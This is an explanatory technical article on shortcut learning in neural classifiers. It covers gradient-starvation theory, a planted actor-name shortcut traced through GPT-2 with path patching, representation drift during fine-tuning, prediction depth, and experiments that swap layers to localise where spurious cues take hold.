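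The exclusive-or weights also grow at a compounding rate, but their initial push is much weaker. Since $x_3$ alone predicts the label, every unit is pushed towards it, whatever its other weights are. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ predicts the label alone, so a unit gets a useful push only to the extent that it already combines them in the right way. The initial push towards $x_3$ is stronger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{D}$, or 100 if there are 10,000 inputs. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is $x_3$ on almost every example.

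The third phase takes up most of training. Examples that agree with the shortcut now have a large positive margin $\gamma$, and the exceptions have an equally large negative one. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the weight on the shortcut changes at each step by about

$$\Delta w_3 \approx \eta\, w_3\left(1-\lambda-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}\right)$$

The shortcut's weight keeps growing, but more and more slowly. The bound on the growth of the exclusive-or weights contains the factor $e^{-\gamma}$, so confidence from the shortcut limits their growth. By the theorem, after about as many steps as it would take to learn the exclusive-or alone, accuracy is close to 100% on the examples that agree with the shortcut and close to zero on the exceptions.

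### When exceptions are rare but not vanishing

The theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero faster than $1/\log D$ as $D$ grows. A constant 5% doesn't meet this condition. The shortcut's weight then stops growing when the bracket in the last formula reaches zero, at $\gamma = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. For $\lambda = 0.05$ this is 2.94, the value at which the pull on the word disappeared in the table.

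LaBonte and Muthukumar have only simulations and a simplified calculation for this case. In a simulation with 100 inputs and 10% exceptions, the exclusive-or stayed suppressed. With a larger share of exceptions, several units began to learn it around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Some units then specialised in the exclusive-or and others in the shortcut, and the network never fully dropped the shortcut.

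The simplified calculation treats a single unit whose shortcut weight has already levelled off. Its exclusive-or weight grows at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma$, where $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is the remaining pull per example, 0.095 in the 95/5 mixture. If the exclusive-or weight starts at 0.001, the formula gives these times for it to overtake the shortcut's weight:

| Share of exceptions | Margin at which the shortcut levels off | Remaining pull per 100 examples | Time to overtake (steps × learning rate) |
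|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 9.5 | 27 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 2.0 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.2 | 571 |

When 5% of the training examples are exceptions, the classifier learns to use context late in training. When only 0.1% are exceptions, learning to use it takes about 21 times as long. A run with a fixed number of steps may therefore be long enough at 5% but too short at 0.1%.

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) reports experiments that support the same conclusion. The core features depended on the product of several inputs, sometimes ten or more, and the shortcuts were simpler features of the same kind. The network took longer to learn the core feature when the shortcut was simpler or agreed with the label more often. With an unlimited supply of new examples, it still learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. With limited data, the delay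 led to lower accuracy.

### How far the theorem reaches

Unlike a classifier like BERT, the network in this theorem has only two layers and no attention, and it starts from small random weights. A pretrained model already has some features that combine neighbouring words, so context may start at less of a disadvantage to the single word. On the other hand, the theorem assumes fresh examples at every step, while fine-tuning usually goes through the same reviews several times, so the model can memorise the exceptions.

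The theorem's setup also differs from the film and car reviews. Its shortcut $x_3$ is separate from the two inputs that determine the label, and neither of those predicts anything alone. In the 95/5 mixture, "unpredictable" is both the shortcut and one of the two inputs to the exclusive-or. It predicts 95% of the labels because most of the reviews are about films. A unit that has learned the word has therefore already learned half of what it needs for the interaction. We can't infer from the theorem whether this would speed up learning the context or leave it just as suppressed.

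The optimiser matters too. The theorem covers plain SGD, but Puli and colleagues ran their experiments on real data with Adam, which rescales the update for each weight. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared the two optimisers on handwritten digits with a small coloured patch that revealed the class. On test images with the patch colours swapped, a network trained with Adam still got 86% right, compared with 66.6% for SGD.

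However, learning more features at once isn't always better. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared SGD, which learns features one after another, strongest first, with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns strong and weak features at the same speed. The shortcut was a single pixel whose position revealed the digit. SGD relied on the pixel less than Muon did when the pixel was faint and the digit's shape was the stronger feature, but more than Muon did when the pixel was bright. If a word's polarity is already strong in the pretrained vectors, it would resemble the bright pixel.

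### Where the accounts disagree

All of these accounts predict that a classifier will make most of its mistakes on the exceptions, and most imply that more exceptions would help. They differ on whether more training would help. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations and in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the classifier eventually learns to use the context if exceptions are common enough and new examples keep arriving. In Puli and colleagues' linear task, the classifier has already fitted its finite training set, and further training only brings it closer to a solution that relies on the shortcut. A developer with five car reviews is in the second situation, and training on the same reviews again may only help the classifier memorise them.

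The papers also seem to disagree about margins. Shah and colleagues object that networks rely on simple features even when this leaves a small margin, since a boundary that used all the features would lie further from the examples. Puli and colleagues attribute shortcuts to training that favors large margins. Part of the conflict comes from measuring different things. Pezeshki and colleagues note that the max-margin results for neural networks concern distances between the network's internal vectors, and that the margin there can be large even when the margin between the inputs is small.

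The most practically important disagreement is about what the network has learned by the end of training. Under starvation, it may never develop the contextual feature. Qiu and colleagues found instead that separate groups of units had learned the shortcut and the core feature, and that retraining only the last layer on balanced data reduced the influence of the shortcut units. A classifier that misclassifies "unpredictable steering" may therefore have no internal representation of the complaint, or it may have one and give it too little weight. Shah and colleagues' shuffling test can't distinguish these possibilities, because it shows only that the output doesn't depend on a feature.

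## How does one name change the verdict inside a language model?

Shuffling a feature shows whether a classifier's output depends on it, but not which parts of the network are responsible. Planting a shortcut deliberately makes it easier to trace through the network, because researchers already know which word caused the mistake. Eshuijs and colleagues did this with GPT-2, using the names of actors.

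A name is a convenient choice because, unlike "unpredictable", it hardly ever affects what the label should be.

### Seventy-two reviews

The researchers trained GPT-2 on roughly 24,000 film reviews in which they had tied a few actors' names to a label, with "good" actors appearing in positive reviews and "bad" actors in negative ones. Because GPT-2 predicts the next token, they put each review into a prompt that ends where the label should come. The model's verdict is the label it gives the higher probability.

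They then inserted the names into test reviews with the opposite label and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell. In the main experiment, each name appeared in 72 training reviews, or 0.3% of the total (printed once in the paper as 0.03%).

| Test reviews | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with a "bad" actor inserted | 84.1% | 54.3% | 29.8 |
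| Negative, with a "good" actor inserted | 69.9% | 33.4% | 36.5 |

The classifier was right less than half the time on negative reviews that mentioned a "good" actor. This problem would be easy to miss in an ordinary test set, since only about three reviews per thousand would contain the name.

These averages combine results that differ greatly between actors. The researchers also varied how often a name occurred, from 0.1% to 1% of the training reviews. At 1%, the classifier failed almost completely on reviews with a misleading name.

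The classifier was only about 77% accurate to begin with, averaged over the two classes, so many of its verdicts were probably close calls. Suppose a "bad" name lowers every score by the same amount. A 30-point loss of accuracy on positive reviews then means that about 30% of them had scores between zero and the size of that drop. A classifier with fewer close calls would lose less accuracy from the same change in score.

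### Logit difference

To find out where in the network the name has its effect, we need a measure that is finer than right or wrong. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. Softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels:

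$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{pos}} - \ell_{\text{neg}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{pos}}}{p_{\text{neg}}}$$

The logit difference is the log-odds of the two labels, just as the score $s$ is in a BERT classifier. A name that lowers the difference by 2 divides the odds of a positive verdict by about 7.

Probabilities would be a worse measure because they change very little near 0 and 1. Raising the log-odds by 2 moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but it moves 0.99 only to 0.999. The logit difference also splits neatly into parts. If $w_{\text{pos}}$ and $w_{\text{neg}}$ are the output weights for the two labels and $h$ is the final vector, then

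$$\Delta = (w_{\text{pos}} - w_{\text{neg}})\cdot h$$

Since $h$ is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added, each attention head contributes separately to $\Delta$. These contributions can be separated only approximately because of the rescaling step before the output.

### Path patching

A head can also affect the verdict indirectly, by changing what later heads do. Activation patching, which swaps a vector and recomputes the rest of the network, can't separate the direct and indirect effects. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to separate them. The paper studies how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and on sentences like this the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

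Path patching measures the effect of one head on a chosen target, which can be the output or another head:

1. Run the model on the original text and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on a second text that lacks the information of interest, and store those outputs too. For the sentence about Mary and John, the second text used three unrelated names. For an actor shortcut, it could be the same review with another actor's name.
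3. Run the original text again, but let the target receive the chosen head's output from the second text. The other heads on the way to the target keep their original outputs, so they can't pass the change on.
4. Compute everything after the target as usual and see how much the logit difference has changed.

The researchers first target the output to find the heads that affect the answer directly. They then target those heads to find the ones that affect them, and so work backwards towards the input. The result is a circuit, a subset of the network's components that accounts for most of its performance on a task. For the Mary and John example, the circuit had 26 of GPT-2's 144 heads.

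An invented example shows how to read the results. Suppose the logit difference for a favourable review is +1.5 with a neutral name and −0.5 with a "bad" actor's name, so the name has an effect of −2. If patching one head in the second case brings the logit difference up to +0.7, that patch has undone

$$\frac{0.7 - (-0.5)}{1.5 - (-0.5)} = 60\%$$

of the effect. It has also corrected the verdict, although 40% of the effect remains.

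### From the first MLP layer to the last attention heads

In Eshuijs and colleagues' classifier, the name affected the verdict mainly through a few attention heads in the late layers. These heads attend to the actor's name and move the logit difference towards the label that went with that name in training. The most important was head 11.2, which is in the last of GPT-2's twelve layers (the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero).

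The late attention heads rely heavily on information that the first MLP layer adds to the name's vector. Only one round of attention comes before that layer, so its output still depends mostly on the name. The shortcut therefore starts in an early layer and takes effect in a late one.

Late heads can use information from an early layer because the layers in between add to the name's vector without replacing it. Wang and colleagues tested directly whether late heads can use this information. They took the vector at a name's position just after the first MLP layer and calculated what three heads in layers 9 and 10 would write if they attended only to that position. The name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

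But the first MLP layer may not be specific to the shortcut. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Mary and John, a task that involves no shortcut, it was the only MLP layer whose removal alone seriously damaged performance. The layer may simply put every word into a form that later layers can use. In that case, the first layer supplies the actor's identity, and the link between the actor and the label is mostly in the late heads.

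The late heads in the name shortcut also seem to differ from those GPT-2 normally uses for sentiment. For short sentences such as "I thought this movie was wonderful, I loved it", Tigges and colleagues identified a circuit of nine heads that did not include 11.2. The strongest were 10.4, 9.2, 10.1 and 8.5, and all of these except 8.5 attended mainly to the adjective and the verb. But their GPT-2 had not been fine-tuned on reviews, and when Eshuijs and colleagues trained further classifiers, the leading heads varied between them. Several late heads can apparently learn this function, so the shortcut won't necessarily use 11.2 in another classifier.

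### A premature decision

Eshuijs and colleagues describe these heads as making premature decisions, because they favour a label before the model has processed the whole input. "Premature" here means that the main head responds to the name without taking account of what the reviewer says about the film. It can't mean early in the network, since that head is in the last layer. Observing these premature decisions led them to a method for tracing verdicts back to individual words.

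GPT-2's design makes such decisions easier. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, whereas in BERT it can also attend to later ones. In "unpredictable steering", the vector at "unpredictable" contains nothing about steering at any layer, so a late head that copies from that position gets a vector that "steering" could not have corrected. In "the steering is unpredictable", the correction is possible because "steering" comes first. GPT-2 can still get the first phrase right by combining the two words at the position of "steering" or later, but then the late head has to copy from there instead.

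### Switching the heads off

A head that attends to a name doesn't necessarily affect the verdict, so Eshuijs and colleagues tested their circuit by patching it alone. This restored 57% of the shortcut's effect in one case and 69% in another. The rest must depend on components outside the circuit. Similarly, *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single block of layers was responsible for shortcut learning in image models.

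Disabling the shortcut heads cut the accuracy loss from 30 percentage points to 6. This is strong evidence that the classifier uses these heads, but it doesn't mean they account for four-fifths of the effect. As in the invented example, a patch that undoes 60% of the effect can be enough to correct a verdict. If most reviews aren't close calls, the remaining effect will change few verdicts.

The number could also understate how much the main heads matter. Wang and colleagues found that when they disabled the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, other heads that had been doing little began to copy it instead. If the name classifier has similar backup heads, they would reduce the measured effect of switching off the main ones.

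Disabling the heads is safe only if the classifier doesn't need them for anything else. Hatua found that the last three layers of GPT-2 were the most important for 13 of 15 kinds of change in context, including negation and sarcasm. Switching off all attention in those layers could therefore also damage the model's use of context. Eshuijs and colleagues' repair is narrower, and the classifier can safely ignore an actor's name.

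### How fine-tuning moves a word

Circuit analysis starts with a trained classifier, but *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares a model before and after fine-tuning to see how its representation of the irrelevant word changed.

The researchers used RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and Amazon product reviews. From a sample of 50,000 training reviews, they removed every negative review that contained "book" and every positive review that contained "movie". Then they gave the model one word at a time, with only the usual start and end markers around it, and averaged the vectors from the last layer. They did this for all 50,265 tokens in the vocabulary to find which words had the most similar vectors.

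After fine-tuning, the model represented the neutral words "movie" and "book" as if they expressed opinions. The nearest neighbours of "movie" had included "film", "music" and "picture", but now included "flawed", "disappointing" and "wasted". "Book" moved from near "library" and "store" to near "perfect" and "remarkable".

To measure this, Chew and colleagues took the word's $K = 100$ nearest neighbours from before and after fine-tuning. They gave each neighbour to a reference classifier $f^*$, which they had trained on unfiltered reviews, and compared the probabilities of a positive label:

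$$\text{spurious score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|f^*(\mathcal{N}_i^{\text{before}}) - f^*(\mathcal{N}_i^{\text{after}})\right|$$

For example, if the tenth neighbour was a word with a 50% probability before fine-tuning and one with a 5% probability afterwards, that pair would contribute 45 points. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews but 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones.

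"Film" scored 0.03 in both cases, although it had been one of the closest neighbours of "movie". So the model had learned a negative association with the word "movie" rather than with films in general.

The filtering was extreme, since each word always appeared with the same label. Chew and colleagues repeated the experiment with words that matched their label only 80% or 90% of the time. "Movie" still moved towards negative words and "book" towards positive ones, and they moved further at 90%. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the vectors, without scores, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

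This can also happen without any filtering. In a standard set of film review sentences, 92% of those containing "spielberg" are positive. Before fine-tuning, the word's neighbours were mostly similar-looking names, such as "spiegel" and "goldberg". Afterwards they included "exquisite" and "remarkable".

These results don't show which layer moved the word. Chew and colleagues examined only the last layer's output, and their average included the vectors at the start and end markers. If late attention heads copy a label from "movie" to those markers, as in Eshuijs and colleagues' circuit, the average will move towards negative words even if the embedding of "movie" has hardly changed. Both findings could therefore result from the same process.

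### Keeping words where they were

If the trouble is that fine-tuning moves neutral words, one remedy is to limit how far the model can change. Chew and colleagues tried four versions, which they call NFL, for "doN't Forget your Language". The simplest freezes the pretrained model and trains only the output layer. Another freezes the model but adds a set of trainable vectors, known as continuous prompts, to guide it. A third trains everything but penalises changes in each token's output vector. The fourth penalises changes in the weights:

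$$\text{loss} + \lambda\sum_i\left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\,0}\right)^2$$

where $\theta_i^{\,0}$ is the pretrained value of weight $\theta_i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike ordinary weight decay, this penalty pulls the weights back towards the pretrained model.

The test used unfiltered reviews that contained "movie" or "book". The first five methods in this table all trained on the filtered reviews:

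| Training method | Spurious score of "movie" | Accuracy on reviews with "movie" or "book" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.4 | 53.3% |
| Frozen model | 0 | 77.3% |
| Penalty on changes in output vectors | 2.28 | 85.7% |
| Penalty on changes in weights | 4.83 | 91.3% |
| Frozen model with trainable prompts | 0 | 92.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered reviews | 0.09 | 95.6% |

The best two methods remove most of the damage. They lower accuracy only slightly on reviews filtered like the training data, from 95.7% to 95.3% with the weight penalty and to 94.2% with the trainable prompts.

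The results from Chew and colleagues suggest that the movement of irrelevant words is only part of the problem, although they conclude that it is the main problem. The frozen model can't move any words, yet it still did 12 points worse on unfiltered test reviews than on filtered ones. Its output layer can learn that a text containing "movie" is negative as long as the pretrained vectors show that the word is there. The penalty on output vectors also kept "movie" closer to its original place than the penalty on weights did, but it gave lower accuracy.

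Another of their comparisons suggests that a classifier can rely on a shortcut and still learn many of the features it should have used. After ordinary fine-tuning on the filtered reviews, they retrained only the output layer on unfiltered ones. Accuracy rose from 53.3% to 88.9%, or to 83.1% when they used only 5% of the unfiltered reviews. The last layer's vectors therefore still contained most of the information needed for a correct verdict, but the original output layer had given it too little weight. The retrained classifier was still almost seven points less accurate than the one trained on unfiltered reviews from the start.

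### Newer models and unplanted shortcuts

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Eshuijs and colleagues studied only its small version in this detail. Newer small models can learn planted shortcuts too. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on film review sentences in which capitalisation indicated the label. When capitalisation matched the label in 99% of cases, Llama's accuracy on clean sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%. The capitalisation cue was much more common than an actor's name in 0.3% of reviews, so these results don't show that newer models would pick up a rare name as readily as GPT-2 did.

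Late heads can also cause mistakes when nobody has planted anything. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models often preferred answers like "frog". They ranked the correct answer above the wrong one on only 45% to 58% of negated prompts, compared with more than 90% of the same prompts without negation. But adding "not" moved the logit difference in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, so the models responded to the word, but too weakly.

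To test whether late attention caused the errors, Zhou and colleagues restricted the heads from a chosen layer upwards to the first token and the current one, so they couldn't bring in information from the rest of the prompt. Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%, and Mistral's from 45.2% to 65.9%. They chose the best layer for each model on the same prompts, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new ones. That layer was always in the second half of the network. The researchers traced these heads to pretraining, so shortcuts of this kind don't depend on a biased set of reviews.

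The task there is completing a sentence. The same is true of the physics problems in *Confidence Without Cause*, where Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) cancelled the influence of an irrelevant detail on Qwen2.5-7B by disabling four attention heads in one layer. We can't tell from either result how common such shortcuts are in sentiment classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava found no reliance on irrelevant patterns in sentiment classifiers, and they report that training against the patterns they had suspected didn't help.

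### A name is not an opinion

None of these experiments tested a word whose polarity reverses between domains, such as "unpredictable", and such a word may behave differently from a name. GPT-2 had to learn during fine-tuning which actors were "good". But it may already treat "unpredictable" as slightly positive or negative before it sees any labelled reviews, because the polarity of many words can be read from its first layer. The early layers might then contribute part of the verdict for that word, whereas for an actor they may only identify the name.

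The repairs would also work less well. Disabling the heads that respond to "unpredictable" would help with complaints about steering but remove useful evidence from film reviews. Keeping the word near its pretrained neighbours would protect it from the bias of film reviews, but it would still have to affect the verdict differently in each context.

A direct test would be to train a classifier on film reviews, give it "the steering is unpredictable" and use path patching to compare two routes to the verdict. One runs straight from "unpredictable" to the late heads, and the other first combines the word with "steering". If the classifier labeled the sentence positive, the test would show whether it had failed to combine the words or had combined them and given the result too little weight.

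## Are shortcuts confined to the early layers?

Shortcuts may not always be confined to the early layers. Eshuijs and colleagues traced an actor-name shortcut in GPT-2 from the first MLP layer to attention heads near the output. But that was one planted cue in one small model, and other researchers have built successful repairs on the assumption that shallow layers hold the shortcut and deep layers hold the features the task requires.

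In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) attached a small extra classifier to the third of BERT's twelve layers. They assumed that the bottom layers mainly encode words and simple grammar, so if this classifier gets an example right with high confidence, a shortcut can probably solve it. Whenever the extra classifier gave the correct label a probability $p$ above 0.8, they multiplied the example's weight in the main classifier's training by $1-p$. They also added noise to the tokens on which the extra classifier relied most. Accuracy on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading, rose from 62.4% to 71.2%.

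This success doesn't confirm the assumption, because the method may only need a classifier that is worse at hard examples than at easy ones. The layer-3 classifier was also less shallow than Ghaddar and colleagues wanted. When they gave it "his knees were bothering him" and "He was in tip-top condition", it assigned the right label, contradiction, a probability of 0.77. To keep it focused on easy examples, they had to reduce the weight of examples that the main classifier performed poorly on.

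Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models*, tested the assumption more directly. They put a classifier on every layer of BERT and trained it to recognise duplicate questions from the website Quora. Duplicates tend to share many words, so word overlap is a shortcut. The classifiers on all layers did about equally well when overlap pointed to the right answer. They all did worse when it pointed to the wrong one, and those on layers 1 to 5 did much worse than the higher ones. RoBERTa showed almost the same pattern.

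So the high layers contained the shortcut too, and the low layers differed mainly in having less information about the real task. Even that difference may depend partly on which positions the classifiers used. Wang and colleagues used only the vector at the classification token, which by layer 3 has had few layers in which to take in information from other positions. Ghaddar and colleagues' layer-3 classifier could attend to every position, and without the reduced weights for hard examples it got 92.9% of its Quora training pairs right.

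### Prediction depth

The best evidence for the simple claim comes from images. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, measured how many layers a network needs before its answer settles. At each layer, they compared the vector for an image with the vectors for a sample of training images, found the 29 closest, and let their labels vote. If $f_k(x)$ is the result of the vote at layer $k$, the prediction depth of image $x$ is

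$$\text{PD}(x) = \min\{k : f_k(x) = f_i(x) \text{ for all } i > k\}$$

Suppose we did the same for a film review, and the votes were positive at layer 1, negative at layer 2 and positive from layer 3 onwards. The prediction depth would be 3, because the vote never changes after that.

Murali and colleagues argue that a spurious cue does harm only if it is easier for the network than the core features. They call a cue harmful if breaking its link with the label in the training data would make the labels harder to predict. The same cue can therefore be harmful for one network and benign for another. For example, a white patch might appear at the bottom left of every even digit and at the bottom right of every odd one. Only a network that can tell left from right can use the patch.

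To test this, they stacked two pictures one above the other, as Shah and colleagues had done. The top picture was the cue and the bottom one was the core feature, and in training both always indicated the right label. They then blanked out the top picture and measured how often a ResNet-18, a common image network, still chose the right label. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Cue, with its mean prediction depth | Core feature, with its mean prediction depth | Accuracy without the cue |
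|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a plane or car (6.8) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Handwritten digit (2.2) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 50.8% |
| Photograph of a plane or car (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Handwritten digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Photograph of a plane or car (6.8) | Handwritten digit (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese character with a white patch (1.1) | Handwritten digit (2.2) | 68.8% |

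The network ignored the cue when it was harder than the core feature and relied on it almost completely when it was much easier. In the last row, the two depths are close, and the results had a standard deviation of 20 points over four runs. Murali and colleagues conclude that in such cases a network may learn either feature, depending on its random starting weights.

They also trained a network on ten Japanese characters, with a white patch whose position indicated the class. The patch reduced the mean prediction depth from 5.25 to 1.06. The network correctly classified only about 8% of characters without the patch, compared with 98% for a network that had never seen the patch.

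This supports only half of the simple claim. The patch was readable in the first layer, but the deeper layers did not recover the correct answer when the patch was missing.

A more realistic example is the detection of collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, which is visible in the image, so a network can learn to detect the drain. Murali and colleagues compared ill patients with drains, and ill patients without them, to the same group of healthy patients. The chance that their network ranked a random ill patient above a random healthy one (the AUC) was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without.

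In a network with 121 layers, the mean prediction depth was 53 when all the ill patients had drains and 75 when none did. The drains made the answer settle earlier, but still nearly halfway through the network. The depths clustered around layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two clusters were visible after one pass through the training data, while the third grew as training continued.

Early settling doesn't prove that a network relies on a shortcut, since the digits also have a low prediction depth simply because they are easy. Like a linear probe, prediction depth can't show which information the network uses. If the cue and the core feature both indicate the right label, the vote will stay the same even if deeper layers begin to represent the core feature.

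### Cues that appear at different depths

Some cues become detectable in later layers than others. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) added artificial cues to chest X-rays so that the cue always indicated the disease. It fitted probes to the layers of a ResNet-18 and measured their confidence as the distance of their probabilities from 0.5. When the cue was faint noise across the whole image, probes on the earliest layers were far more confident than those of a network trained on clean images. When the cue was a small square, this difference appeared only in the later layers.

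Boland and colleagues suggest that noise requires less processing than a square. But Murali and colleagues' white patch was also a small square, and most networks would have needed only one layer to detect it. Part of the difference may arise because Boland and colleagues' probes average over all positions in the image, which dilutes the signal from a small square, while Murali and colleagues' comparison keeps positions separate. The layer at which a cue seems to appear can depend on the method used to detect it.

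A cue that appears early can also gain influence later. *SpurAudio* (2026) reports a similar test for sounds, with background noise as the cue. In one network, accuracy after the first block was already 5 to 8 percentage points lower when the usual link between sound and background was missing. By the final layer, the gap was about 10 points.

### Exchanging clean and skewed layers

These measurements show where a cue is readable, but not which layers cause the mistakes. To find out, Tsoy and Konstantinov, in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained matching networks on clean images, where the cue was unrelated to the label, and on skewed images, where it nearly always matched the label. They then swapped parts between the networks.

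An invented example with only two parts shows the idea. The extractor is everything before the last layer, and the output layer turns its features into an answer. Suppose the four combinations make these errors on clean test images:

| Extractor trained on | Output layer trained on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | Clean images | 5% |
| Skewed images | Skewed images | 25% |
| Clean images | Skewed images | 9% |
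| Skewed images | Clean images | 7% |

The skew costs 20 percentage points in total. The extractor's encoding of the spurious feature is the damage it adds when the output layer has learned from skewed images. Its forgetting of core features is the damage it adds when the output layer has learned from clean ones. If $E(f,c)$ is the error of extractor $f$ with output layer $c$, then

$$\text{encoding} = E(f_{\text{skew}}, c_{\text{skew}}) - E(f_{\text{clean}}, c_{\text{skew}}) = 25 - 9 = 16$$

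$$\text{forgetting} = E(f_{\text{skew}}, c_{\text{clean}}) - E(f_{\text{clean}}, c_{\text{clean}}) = 7 - 5 = 2$$

The extractor therefore accounts for 80% of the encoding and 10% of the forgetting, and the output layer accounts for the other 20% and 90%. The extractor's two percentages needn't add up to 100%, because they come from different comparisons.

Tsoy and Konstantinov trained two networks in parallel, from the same starting weights, one on clean versions of the images and the other on skewed versions of the same images. They did this rather than attach a new output layer to a finished extractor because layers that learn together develop differently from layers added afterwards. The networks shared some layers, which learned from only one version, while the second network's remaining layers learned from the other version. Any difference in error therefore came from the data.

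They used three datasets:

- photographs of ten kinds of object, with a handwritten digit in the corner as a watermark
- birds in front of land or water
- faces labelled as blond or not blond, with gender as the cue

The stronger version of the skew replaced 127 of every 128 images with ones in which the cue matched the label. This raised ResNet-18's error on clean images from 4.3% to 25.3% when the cue was a strong watermark, from 2.1% to 18.2% when it was the background, and from 5.9% to 19.4% when it was gender. The experiments also included two other convolutional networks and DeiT-Ti, a small transformer for images.

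### No single block is responsible

Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks, with the output layer as the last. Training one block on clean images and the other five on skewed ones removed at most 78% of the damage, while training one block on skewed images and the other five on clean ones caused at most 24% of it.

The blocks' separate contributions also don't sum to the total damage. For the watermark in ResNet-18, they came to 144% of it for encoding but only 11% for forgetting. Correcting one block could even increase the error, as in VGG-11, a convolutional network, where training only the fifth block on clean faces raised it from 21.3% to 32.5%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that this block was then badly suited to carrying the gender cue, so the other blocks mixed the cue with the core features and damaged those features.

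To allow for these interactions, they exchanged the first block, then the first two, and so on, and recorded how much each additional block contributed. These are the percentages for DeiT-Ti under the stronger skew, starting from the input:

| Measure and cue | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding: watermark | 1 | 40 | 40 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
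| Encoding: background | 1 | 19 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Encoding: gender | 2 | 5 | 9 | 19 | 59 | 7 |
| Forgetting: watermark | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 81 |
| Forgetting: background | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 23 | 69 |
| Forgetting: gender | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 85 |

The networks encode a shortcut cue before the core features lose their influence, but how early they encode it depends on the cue. DeiT-Ti encodes the watermark mostly in the second and third blocks and the gender cue mostly in the fifth. Across all four networks and three datasets, the output layer accounts for 67% to 88% of the forgetting, so the core features lose most of their influence at the end of the network. This is nearly the opposite of the simple claim that shortcuts are confined to the early layers.

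In DeiT-Ti, an output layer trained on clean images would have avoided 81% of the watermark's damage, even with all five earlier blocks trained on skewed images. Those blocks must still have contained most of the information the task required, which is why retraining only the last layer can help. "Forgetting" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what happens in the output layer.

The output layer's share of the forgetting also depends on how many exceptions the training data contains. When Tsoy and Konstantinov replaced only 15 of every 16 images, that share fell from 81% to 64% for the watermark in DeiT-Ti, and the earlier blocks' share rose.

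The first block can pass on the cue and still score low, because encoding measures the difference between a block trained on skewed images and one trained on clean images. A block that passes on the cue equally well in both cases scores zero. The networks in the table had already learned general visual features from other photographs, so the first block may have needed little change. When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained DeiT-Ti from random weights, the first block's share of the encoding rose to 24% for the strong watermark and 75% for a fainter one. In the convolutional networks, it stayed below 4% for both watermarks.

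### The angle between sentiment and shortcut

Singh studied this question in text by comparing directions inside Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. At every layer, and at ten points during fine-tuning, Singh averaged the token vectors and fitted two linear probes. One predicted the task label, such as the sentiment of a film review sentence, and the other predicted the shortcut. If their weight vectors are $w_c$ and $w_s$, the measure is

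$$\left|\cos(w_c, w_s)\right| = \frac{|w_c \cdot w_s|}{\|w_c\|\,\|w_s\|}$$

A value of 0 means the directions are at right angles, so moving a vector along the shortcut direction doesn't change the sentiment probe's score. At higher values, the same move changes the score as if the sentiment had changed.

In one experiment, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Both cues are visible in the tokens before the first layer. When the cue was present in 99% of the training sentences, the final value for capitalisation was 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma, or angles of about 74 and 77 degrees. In Singh's plots, this alignment develops most clearly in the later layers. For the speaker prefix, the final value was below 0.01 in both models, although the probes identified the prefix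 almost perfectly.

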